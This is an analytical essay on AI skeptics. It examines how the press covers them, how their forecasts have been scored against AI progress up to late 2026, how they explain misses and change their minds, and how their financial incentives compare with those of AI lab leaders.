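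*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. People from business appeared as sources in 155 of the articles, experts without a company tie in 134, politicians or officials in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in eight.

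The tone was less flattering to the industry than that list might suggest. Articles that stressed benefits outnumbered those that stressed costs, by 46 percent to 37 percent, but 53 percent of articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were also more common than grand claims about its future. Readers of these newspapers would have seen plenty of doubt about AI even without prominent skeptics.

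Few articles made forecasts, however. Nine in ten dealt mainly with the present, and only five of the 208 were mainly about the future. Vicsek and colleagues found almost no mentions of "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Their sample ends before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, and the sample used by Zai and colleagues ends less than two weeks before it. Neither sample shows how newspapers treated forecasts that AI progress would stall once AI became front-page news.

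In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied AI coverage in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. The remaining third included academics, officials and campaigners. Barakat also found that the newspaper tended to present outside experts as skeptics or contrarians regardless of what they said. If so, reporters wanted a skeptic in their stories and put academics in that role. People who already held skeptical views would suit it well, but outside experts were a minority of those quoted.

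The count covers one newspaper over three months, and Barakat works for a public interest firm that wants journalists to quote a wider range of people. Still, the result is so lopsided that a moderate bias in the counting wouldn't reverse it.

Later studies have mostly looked at the themes of AI coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than they had been led to expect and more drama, including comparisons with nuclear weapons. Reporters treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study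 of established American news organisations, found fears about disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and human extinction. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about the technology's effects on society and the economy.

None of these studies counts forecasts that AI progress will stall, or compares how often such forecasts appear with how many researchers believe them. So they can't show whether a skeptic gets more coverage than an equally qualified colleague who expects rapid progress. But they make it hard to believe that the media as a whole prefer skeptics to the industry.

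Marcus thinks the media favour technology executives' forecasts over contrarian ones. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he complained that reporters repeat executives' predictions "without really questioning them". His main example was Musk's claim that AI will do any purely digital task at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which Marcus regards as an old prediction with a new date. He criticised *The Information*, a technology news site, for passing on Musk's forecasts about robots and the economy without looking at his record, and *TIME* for what he considered a soft interview with Altman. He wanted technology reporters to question motives as political reporters do. He said that Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* had challenged Musk, and that Ronan Farrow had challenged Altman in *The New Yorker*.

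Marcus chose these examples himself, and he competes with the same executives for attention. But Vicsek and colleagues measured something close to his complaint. In 52 of their articles, the only people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. About 71 percent of those articles stressed the benefits, and about 21 percent stressed the drawbacks, usually because the journalist had added their own criticism. Reporters at *The New York Times* did this far more often than those at *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the 41 articles that quoted only people without a stake, or nobody at all, 12 percent stressed the benefits. Some of that difference must come from the subjects, since a story about a product launch needs different sources from one about police surveillance. Even so, the difference fits Marcus's claim that executives often go unchallenged.

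Reporters may also have a good reason, unrelated to favouritism, to quote executives. When the head of a large AI company says what it will build next year, the statement is news even if it turns out to be wrong, because investors and rivals will act on it. A professor who says it won't work has to interest reporters in some other way, such as by being well known for disagreeing, which may be why reporters keep quoting the same few skeptics.

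Marcus has had no trouble getting published. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a series of his commentaries from 2025 and 2026, including one from February 2025 in which he argued that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". A skeptic can benefit greatly from media coverage even while the industry gets most of the quotes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred executives and engineers share two-thirds of the attention while four famous skeptics share a tenth. Each skeptic then gets nearly four times as much as each person from the industry. Marcus could therefore be right about the coverage even if his critics are right about his incentives.

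### What do worried readers want?

Editors must also consider what people will read, and Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published by the polling organisation AP-NORC in October 2026, reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

People who say that AI is developing too fast are not necessarily a huge market for skeptics, because they presumably think it is developing quickly. A forecaster who predicts a stall tells them that they have misread the situation. Some may find that reassuring, which is roughly what Newton meant when he wrote about the comforts of skepticism. Others may feel that the forecaster isn't taking their worry seriously and prefer to hear from someone who shares it.

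People who dislike AI for different reasons want to read different stories. An illustrator who thinks AI companies stole her work may enjoy reading that those companies are going bankrupt. A parent who fears that chatbots will harm a teenager gains little from hearing that LLMs will never reach general intelligence, because the teenager can already use a chatbot. An office worker who is afraid of losing a job might be happier than either of them to read that AI progress will stall. Marcus also addressed that fear, in an April 2026 commentary in *Fortune* on why AI "isn't going to take your job (yet)".

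The poll didn't measure which articles people wanted to read, and attitudes are a poor predictor of that. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public opinion, describes a study in which following AI news could produce trust and fear at the same time. Someone who feels both might click on a story about AI curing cancer and also on one about AI going rogue.

An alarming forecast would often get a commentator more airtime than a skeptical one, because it fits the public's view that AI is powerful and gives viewers a reason to keep watching. On October 5, 2026, Fox Business had Gary Marcus on to discuss his warning that AI will cause deaths. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus called for more regulation and said that the White House's reliance on self-regulation wasn't enough. The headline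 was about deaths, and a viewer could have overestimated how powerful Marcus expects AI to become.

Forecasts of a stall can support a career even if they aren't what most people want. The 64 percent of American adults who gave that answer number around 170 million. Even if all 105,000 subscribers to Zitron's mailing list were among them, they would make up less than a tenth of one percent of that group. A newsletter writer can earn a living from an audience of that size, but a television producer needs a guest who will hold the attention of everyone else.

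## How have skeptics' forecasts turned out, and do skeptics revise them?

Several AI skeptics have made forecasts specific enough to check. Marcus and Brooks publish scores for their own forecasts, and outsiders have graded Marcus's and Zitron's. The scores range from perfect to very poor, partly because graders disagree about what a forecast meant.

### Marcus's predictions for 2024

Marcus made seven predictions about AI in 2024 and later gave himself seven out of seven. At his request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote a critique that compared each prediction with its opposite and judged which better described the year. Habryka gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven.

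| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
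| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Nearly every company was trying to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made enormous profits, and few companies shared the gains |

Marcus says that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick for the second prediction. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so by that measure he was right. The prediction was also bold, since in January 2024 one prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76 percent chance of arriving within the year. Habryka treated GPT-5 as only one example of a massive advance. In 2024 OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer, and Habryka considered them the biggest advance since the invention of the design behind all LLMs. Other people in the discussion thought these models failed in much the same ways as older ones, so even readers who accept Habryka's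 interpretation can dispute whether the advance was "massive". Marcus probably deserves credit for the prediction because he had named a test and passed it, but the prediction was a poor guide to how much AI would improve in 2024.

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" is even vaguer. Habryka took it to mean that few companies would adopt AI and those few would keep it. Marcus replied that trying something out is not adopting it, and that many companies had not seen the returns they expected. Somebody else cited surveys in which business use was growing by 38 to 78 percent a year, but growth rates don't show how many firms use AI. If 5 percent of firms use it and the number grows by 78 percent, only 9 percent use it a year later, which some people would call modest. Habryka also conceded that Marcus might have meant adoption that wouldn't last long, which nobody could have checked after one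 year. A forecast that fewer than 10 percent of American firms would report using AI in a named survey that December would have avoided the argument.

Marcus called the critique uncharitable and "redolent of motivated reasoning". His own critics say roughly the same about him. Many people on Habryka's forum expect AI to advance quickly, so Habryka isn't a neutral judge. But he granted that someone could argue for a score of 4, or at a serious stretch for 5.

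### Marcus's later record

Marcus did better the next year. He counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. By his account, nobody built AGI, GPT-5 was underwhelming, LLMs kept hallucinating, and AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, stayed unreliable. If "high confidence" means about 90 percent, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to get about 15 of the 17 right.

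Marcus again graded himself, and whether a product is underwhelming is a matter of opinion. His predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. If somebody had built a reliable AGI in 2025, he would have been wrong about AGI, hallucinations and agents, so 16 correct answers are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be.

Jessica Taylor, an outsider, confirmed at least one of these forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions*, which evaluated twelve forecasts about that year. Marcus had predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judged only his forecast simply correct, and nine of the others had overestimated AI. Taylor warns that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable short-term predictions, so the sample leans towards optimists.

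In the largest scoring of Marcus's work, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, David Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022, and used Claude and ChatGPT to judge the claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the checkable claims, and did best when he criticised something specific and technical.

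The breakdown by type of claim is more informative than the total. In an online discussion that Frontpage reproduces, Goldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57 percent of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41 percent of his 63 claims about a bubble. His weakest group of claims was that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was "hitting a wall". Marcus made more of these claims as the evidence against them built up. This is consistent with his having become more stubborn, but he may also simply have been writing more posts.

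Others in the discussion found serious problems with the method. No human had checked Claude's verdicts, which came without reasons or sources, so nobody could see why it had accepted a particular claim. Goldblatt agreed that the result was closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict. Some of the claims were too trivial to test a forecaster, such as the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The method is also circular because it uses an LLM to judge whether Marcus is right that LLMs are unreliable, so he can hardly cite the favourable total without trusting an LLM's judgement.

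### Luu's audit of Zitron

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without trying to favour right or wrong ones, and then read the posts they came from. After dropping predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true, Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly all the rest.

Some of the misses are clear. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. Microsoft's rose by 15 percent and then 17 percent, and revenue at Google's parent company rose by 14 percent, then 15 percent, and then 23 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million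 by the end of the year the forecast covered.

A Reddit user had listed, among Zitron's failures, a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu reasonably left this correct prediction out of Zitron's score, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

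A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. For a forecast with probability *p*, it is

(p − o)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a commentator makes 90 safe predictions at 99.9 percent, all of which come true, and ten bold ones at 99 percent, all of which fail. The safe predictions add almost nothing to the total, while each bold one adds 0.98. The average is about 0.1, which looks excellent. On the ten predictions that people remember and repeat, the average is 0.98, far worse than tossing a coin. Goldblatt's overall figure for Marcus has the same weakness.

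Luu did the audit alone and clearly found Zitron's writing exhausting. Luu says the audit almost certainly contains errors, and has already corrected a passage that confused GPT-5 with the earlier GPT-4.5. Luu owns index funds and a few start-up investments and doesn't work at an AI lab. Another grader might grade some of the vaguer predictions more leniently, but it is hard to see how anyone could count the ones about Meta and Gemini as correct.

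### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has tracked his forecasts for longer than the others. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, when he will be 95. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he made them because hype had led people to expect things like the imminent disappearance of truck-driving jobs. He labelled each prediction "by" or "no earlier than" a certain date, or "not in my lifetime", and has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. In his eighth scorecard, in January 2026, he judged that they had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall, meaning that things had moved more slowly than even he expected.

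A "no earlier than" forecast has an advantage because it stays right for as long as the predicted event doesn't happen. Brooks still deserves credit because he made his forecasts when much of the industry was promising driverless cars within a few years.

His verdicts also depend on definitions he controls. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion started by calvinfo, one reader accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" because he doesn't count Waymo and Zoox robotaxis as self-driving while humans still occasionally intervene. The reader put Waymo's 2024 figure at about 10,000 miles between interventions, and Zoox's at about 28,000. Most passengers would probably call such a car self-driving, though the company might not, because it has to pay people to stand by.

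Brooks interpreted another of his predictions generously. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and in January 2024 he decided that it was LLMs. The date fits, but LLMs are a form of deep learning. To his credit, he chose a technology he has doubts about, after thinking a year earlier that it might be neurosymbolic AI.

Brooks has been less careful outside the scorecard's dated list. When he issued the sixth edition, he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Nearly three years later, it has not come. Because he said only that it "might", he was not strictly wrong, but this also makes the warning harder to test than his dated predictions, and so worth less.

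Brooks recently changed his procedure: he has judged three of the old predictions before their dates and will mention each of the others when its date comes up. He has also added five new ones that run to January 1, 2036, and promises in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* to include them in his yearly scoring. His company, Robust.AI, republishes the results on its website as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, so his record is also a mild advertisement for its carts. That gives him a reason to grade himself kindly, but also a reason to keep the record from becoming embarrassing.

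### Which forecasts survived to December 2026?

Forecasts that AI would stop improving have failed badly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores rose similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Taylor gives a top score of 37.2 percent for late 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent a year later, though its model could use tools.

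AI progress was even faster in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without solving the hardest problem, and that several got full marks in July 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs that a computer could check. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On December 2, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. These results don't fit Zitron's claims in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier.

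Skeptics' forecasts about what AI would be unable to do have a more mixed record. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a hypothetical "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT came out that November and could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun had chosen the example because he thought no text could teach it. He can still maintain that answering a question about a table is very different from handling one, but testing that would require a robot. GPT-4 likewise got most of Marcus's old test questions right.

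Marcus was closer to the truth when he said that making LLMs bigger would bring diminishing returns. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with roughly ten times the computing power of GPT-4, and the model seems to have disappointed even the people who made it. The larger gains came from teaching models to reason and use tools. Marcus's forecast was therefore right if taken to mean that size alone would stop working, but not if taken to mean that AI would stop improving.

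Skeptics were also right that unreliability would persist. Even Habryka gave Marcus full marks on hallucination for 2024. The best-scoring AI on the Remote Labor Index still failed nearly six projects in ten. Cotra thinks AI agents very clearly can't organise a wedding for 100 guests, because they lack the reliability and judgement. When Luu asked ChatGPT to check the article on Zitron, it found real mistakes but also flagged some things that weren't mistakes. A year earlier Luu had found such checks nearly useless, so unreliable systems can still improve a great deal.

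Predictions of a financial crash are the hardest to grade. In August 2025 Marcus compared the industry to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in the air before he falls. "We are off the cliff," he told Fortune (2025). At the end of that year he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. On November 6, 2026, he put the previous day's market losses at $2.5 trillion. If those losses turn out to be the start of a crash, he will have been about right on the outcome but more than a year early, and an investor who sold in August 2025 would have missed any gains in between.

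Marcus expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025, "for a happy reason". He thought researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made genuine progress more likely. Pundits rarely predict their own mistakes, though doing so also gives him an excuse if he is wrong. One of his forecasts for 2026, that work on world models would increase, came true within three months, when LeCun's company raised a billion dollars.

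### Explanations for a miss

Tetlock asked the experts in his long study to explain themselves when events went against them. Most held on to their views more firmly than their failed predictions warranted. In *Expert Political Judgment* he describes seven defences:

1. The conditions on which the forecast depended never came about.
2. An outside shock upset everything.
3. It almost happened.
4. It will still happen, but later.
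5. Politics is too unpredictable for one outcome to prove anything.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
7. Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, used these defences more than foxes did. Any of them can be true in a particular case, but it looks suspicious that experts rarely apply them to their successes by volunteering that a correct forecast nearly went wrong.

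Zitron's admirers often defend him on timing, and told Luu's friend that he "isn't wrong, he's just early". That could be true of a predicted financial crash, but not of a claim that models didn't improve between 2024 and 2026, because later events can't change what happened in those years. AI enthusiasts can sometimes fairly use the same defence. Taylor marked as false a prediction that a model would reach 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. A model using tools got within a point of that score in November 2026. Being eleven months off is still an error in a short-term forecast, but the forecaster had understood the direction of progress.

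A forecaster who blames a miss on bad timing should be able to offer a new date. Zitron has instead moved away from giving dates. After one dated prediction, he stood by it but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bubble popping would look like. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated claims from then on and wondered whether the earlier misses were the reason. Describing the events in advance helps because it stops a forecaster from calling any bad week a collapse, but without a deadline as well, the forecast can never be proven wrong.

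Luu compares Zitron with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. He later admitted that he would have lost the bet but added that England was having "all kinds of problems", which amounted to a weak claim that his prediction had almost come true. Luu had expected him to say that his warnings had prevented the predicted famine, which would have explained why it never came. In 2015 Ehrlich said his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing the book again. He was a university professor with a famous book to defend, and he maintained his position for about half a century.

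Marcus relies more on the first defence, since his forecast was about LLMs without symbolic tools and the systems now doing well have them. In April 2026, according to the website Yespress, he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". He could say this without withdrawing his forecast.

Zitron's supporters have another defence that isn't on Tetlock's list. Luu found that when somebody quotes Zitron's statements from 2024 and 2025 that LLMs could not improve any further, they often deny that he made them. Zitron has similarly questioned whether AI agents have improved. When an interviewer said that people who use them for work had seen them improve, he replied, "have they?" Luu reports that Zitron has since admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

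### Bets and changes of mind

A forecaster who makes a public bet gives up most of these defences in advance. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, and he listed tasks that would settle the bet, but Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet with Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and the loser gives money to charity.

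The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three much harder tasks require AI to produce books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. The other seven tasks are not enough for Brundage to win, so AI must also complete at least one of these three.

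With a year to go, Marcus is more likely to lose the bet than he seemed when Taylor scored the tasks at the end of 2025. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was in checkable form a day after the models found it, which is close to what the task on proofs requires. In June 2026 Claude Fable finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, although the task covers "almost any" game, not just one. A panel might also have to decide whether a great mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The bet's careful wording still leaves some room for dispute, but Marcus did agree to terms under which he could lose.

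Chollet changed his view of LLMs within months. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because everybody had copied its focus on LLMs. At the time, GPT-4o could solve about 5 percent of his ARC puzzles. That December, o3 solved 75.7 percent of them within the contest's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

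He said this a month before he announced Ndea, his own laboratory, when he had a clear reason to play down a competitor. He kept part of his theory, suggesting that o3 works by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which resembles the program search he had been recommending. In 2025 he published a harder set of puzzles, and o3 solved about 3 percent of them. Still, he had set a test that an LLM could pass, and he acknowledged it when one did.

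Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, started from a more skeptical position. In June 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* that made fun of GPT-3 for giving serious answers to nonsensical questions, such as what the world record is for walking across the English Channel. A year later he told an interviewer that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and that he feared machines would soon leave human beings far behind. He was still criticizing the technology around the same time, in an essay for *The Atlantic* about how badly GPT-4 had imitated his prose. Hofstadter had no company or paid newsletter that depended on his doubts, but he had held them for decades and was famous partly because of them, so revising them put some of his reputation at risk.

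Patel was never fully a skeptic, though he expected slower progress than the AI companies did. In 2025 his median estimate for when AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish was 2028. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, in which he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. His podcast depends on interesting discussion of AI, and he could have offered that with either view.

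These cases show that skeptics can revise, but they are a poor sample for estimating how many do, because dramatic changes of mind make news while smaller ones, such as a move from 90 percent sure to 70 percent, usually go unnoticed. Comparing how far each skeptic moved after the same event would be more useful, but few of them publish the probabilities needed for that.

### Does a wrong forecast reveal an incentive?

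Plenty of people with no stake in skepticism have also underestimated AI. In mid-January 2026 Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one that she thought AI had an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20 percent chance. Several people whose views she respects told her she was somewhat too bullish. By August 13 AI had clearly met two of the easier targets, in video games and mathematics, and had probably met a third, a simple text-and-picture game. It had arguably also met the harder mathematical target, research fit for a top journal, although some people doubted that an AI could write up the paper well enough. Planned Obsolescence concludes that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected.

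The count alone is less striking, because her probabilities add up to five successes over the year. She might have expected about three by mid-August, and she got three or four. Her stronger evidence is that a separate forecast, of how long a software task AI can complete, already looked too cautious by early March. She expects faster progress than most people do, and the ability she underestimated most was mathematics, which nearly everyone underestimated.

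Taylor made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In 2023 she guessed that LLMs would still fail in 2025 at something close to a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with specified repetitions. Reasoning models proved her wrong, and she marked herself down for it. A former doubter wrote the essay *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*. According to a summary of it, he blames his mistakes on trusting mainstream institutions to notice big changes and on dismissing any argument that sounded like futurism. A person can have these intellectual habits without earning any money from skepticism. He also notes that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, were very accurate about 2025, except that they tended to underestimate AI companies' revenue.

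People who profit from enthusiasm about AI also make many wrong forecasts. The State of AI Report, which the AI investor Nathan Benaich publishes, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48 percent were fully correct. That is well below the 94 percent Marcus gives himself for 2025, but the report's forecasts are meant to cover unusual events, while Marcus often predicts that something won't happen. Readers can't infer the size of either man's stake from these percentages.

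The size of an error is more informative if other people had the same evidence. Cotra misjudged the speed of progress by perhaps a third or a half. Zitron's statements, taken together, imply that hardly anything improved between the end of 2023 and August 2026. The general difficulty of forecasting can't by itself explain a gap that large. An incentive could be the cause, but so could a strong dislike of the industry or never having used the tools for serious work.

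The direction of the errors is another possible clue. Juho Snellman, a programmer whom Luu quotes, used to think that Zitron was merely incompetent at economic analysis. He now considers the mistakes intentional deception because they favoured Zitron's argument. One case that Luu describes fits that theory poorly. Zitron added up Anthropic's revenue for 2025 and suggested that something was wrong when he reached only $3.6 billion. Timothy B. Lee went through the spreadsheet and found that it left out ten days in February and the last part of October, and treated two months from late August as one. These mistakes lowered the total, as Snellman would expect, but the spreadsheet also counted the first ten days of March twice, which raised it. Someone inventing a low number would not have done that, so the errors look more like those of a careless man who liked the answer and didn't check it.

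## Are skeptics' incentives symmetric with those of lab leaders?

Lab leaders, the founders and chief executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models, also benefit when people believe their forecasts. In Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs*, LeCun advises people to ignore chief executives because of their "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He was responding to executives who warn of lost jobs and human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Those executives could reply that LeCun sells a product too. Even if each side profits from its own forecast, the two aren't equivalent, because lab leaders have far more money at stake than most skeptics, know more about the newest models and have more power over what happens next.

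### An argument that works in both directions

Jessica Taylor, who later scored the forecasts about 2025, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that several pressures push timelines, or predictions of when AGI will arrive, towards early dates regardless of the truth.

One is funding. Funders find a project more attractive if it can succeed soon, so a founder who promises quick success has an advantage over an equally able one who doesn't. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put €1.3 billion into the Human Brain Project, but it never produced the simulation. Governments also spend more on AI when they think another country is about to succeed first, so anyone who wants the money gains by describing a close race.

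Taylor also thought that the way AI researchers treated critics protected forecasts that AI would arrive soon. When Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning in 2018, some researchers replied that everybody already knew, or that he ought to propose something better. If researchers listen only to critics who propose an alternative, each successful criticism gives them a new reason to expect AI soon. They ignore anyone who thinks that the current method won't work and that nothing else is ready.

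LeCun once challenged Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing" deep learning without offering practical alternatives, though he also granted that a critic doesn't need one. LeCun now criticises LLMs and has an alternative with a billion dollars behind it. This meets the standard he set for Marcus, but it also gives him a financial interest in the criticism. Requiring critics to offer alternatives will produce critics with this kind of interest.

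Readers of Taylor's essay objected that they could build an equally good case for bias towards late dates. They argued that researchers who had lived through an AI winter feared that hype would cost them their funding again, so caution sounded responsible. A professor who said that AGI was far away but that narrower AI would transform industry could claim to be doing important work without worrying about its dangers. Other readers pointed out that many people with early timelines worked for nonprofits, which sold no AI. (Nonprofits and universities also gain when a technology seems to need expert guidance.) Taylor replied that these other distortions may well exist and that a forecaster can take them into account alongside the one she described.

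That answer is correct, but it makes her conclusion depend on the relative strength of the distortions, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Taylor also acknowledged that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Six years later, one reader who had worked on practical uses of deep learning returned to the discussion, admitted to having badly underestimated its economic effects, and said that AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. The boosters had a motive to exaggerate in 2019, but the technology also had a lot of room to grow.

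### What lab leaders own

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the financial stakes of one group of lab leaders, its seven co-founders, unusually easy to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the company's filing that Dario Amodei owned 240,637,980 shares, about 1.4 percent of the company. The other six each owned about as much, and the seven together held roughly a tenth. Amodei's shares were worth $14.2 billion at the price investors had paid in the spring. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the public offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) gives the same figure for each of the seven.

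These fortunes respond quickly to what other people believe. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. That drop reduced the value of Amodei's holding by about $3.4 billion, almost as much as the pre-money valuation of LeCun's entire company. *Dario Amodei Net Worth* (International Business Times, 2026) soon reported a 9.1 percent fall in the share price, which on a holding of that size comes to roughly another $2 billion.

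Other leading AI companies have similar valuations. Musk's SpaceX, which makes AI models as well as rockets, went public in June at $1.77 trillion. OpenAI, which is still private, most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). But a company's valuation doesn't show how much of it its leader owns. Altman, testifying alongside Marcus at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, said he had no equity in OpenAI. Even if he owned nothing at all, he had a great deal of standing and power to lose if OpenAI failed.

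The companies have also staked a lot on continued growth. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, those commitments would equal more than 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing at its latest rate of 47 percent a quarter for one more year, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. Anthropic doesn't have to pay all at once, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. Still, a long stall in AI progress would hurt it much more than a short delay.

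Like LeCun's decision to start a company, these commitments suggest sincerity but don't rule out motivated belief.

At $83 each, Amodei's shares were worth about 166,000 times the $120,000 a year that Zitron's newsletter might bring in.

### Seven dimensions

The groups differ in more than money. LeCun needs a column of his own because he has traits of both.

| | Newsletter skeptic | LeCun | Lab leader |
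|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Undisclosed, perhaps six figures a year | Undisclosed share of a company valued at $4.5 billion in March | About $20 billion for Amodei at the offering price |
| Forecast that pays | AI stalls or its makers fail | LLMs hit limits and world models work | AI keeps improving and customers pay for it |
| When it pays | Mostly on publication | Funding now, profits later | Share sales and funding now, profits later |
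| Penalty for error | Some loss of readers and reputation | A failed company | A lower share price and large bills |
| Inside knowledge | Mostly public sources | His own company's research | Models the public hasn't seen |
| Power over the outcome | Very little | A billion dollars for world models | Direct control of a leading AI programme |
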